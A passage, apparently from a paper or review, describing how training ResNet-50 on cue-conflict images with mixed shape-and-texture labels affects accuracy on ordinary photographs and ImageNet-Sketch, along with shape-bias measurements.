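Here $y_s$ is the shape's class, $y_t$ is the texture's class, and γ is the weight given to shape. With γ at 0.8, a chimpanzee with lemon texture is labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Training with these labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% on ordinary photographs and from 23.8% to 28.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. Labelling such images by shape alone raised sketch accuracy almost as much, to 27.9%, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape biases of 26% for the network trained with mixed labels and 28% for the one trained with shape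 labels, yet both recognised more sketches than any of the robust ResNet-50s.
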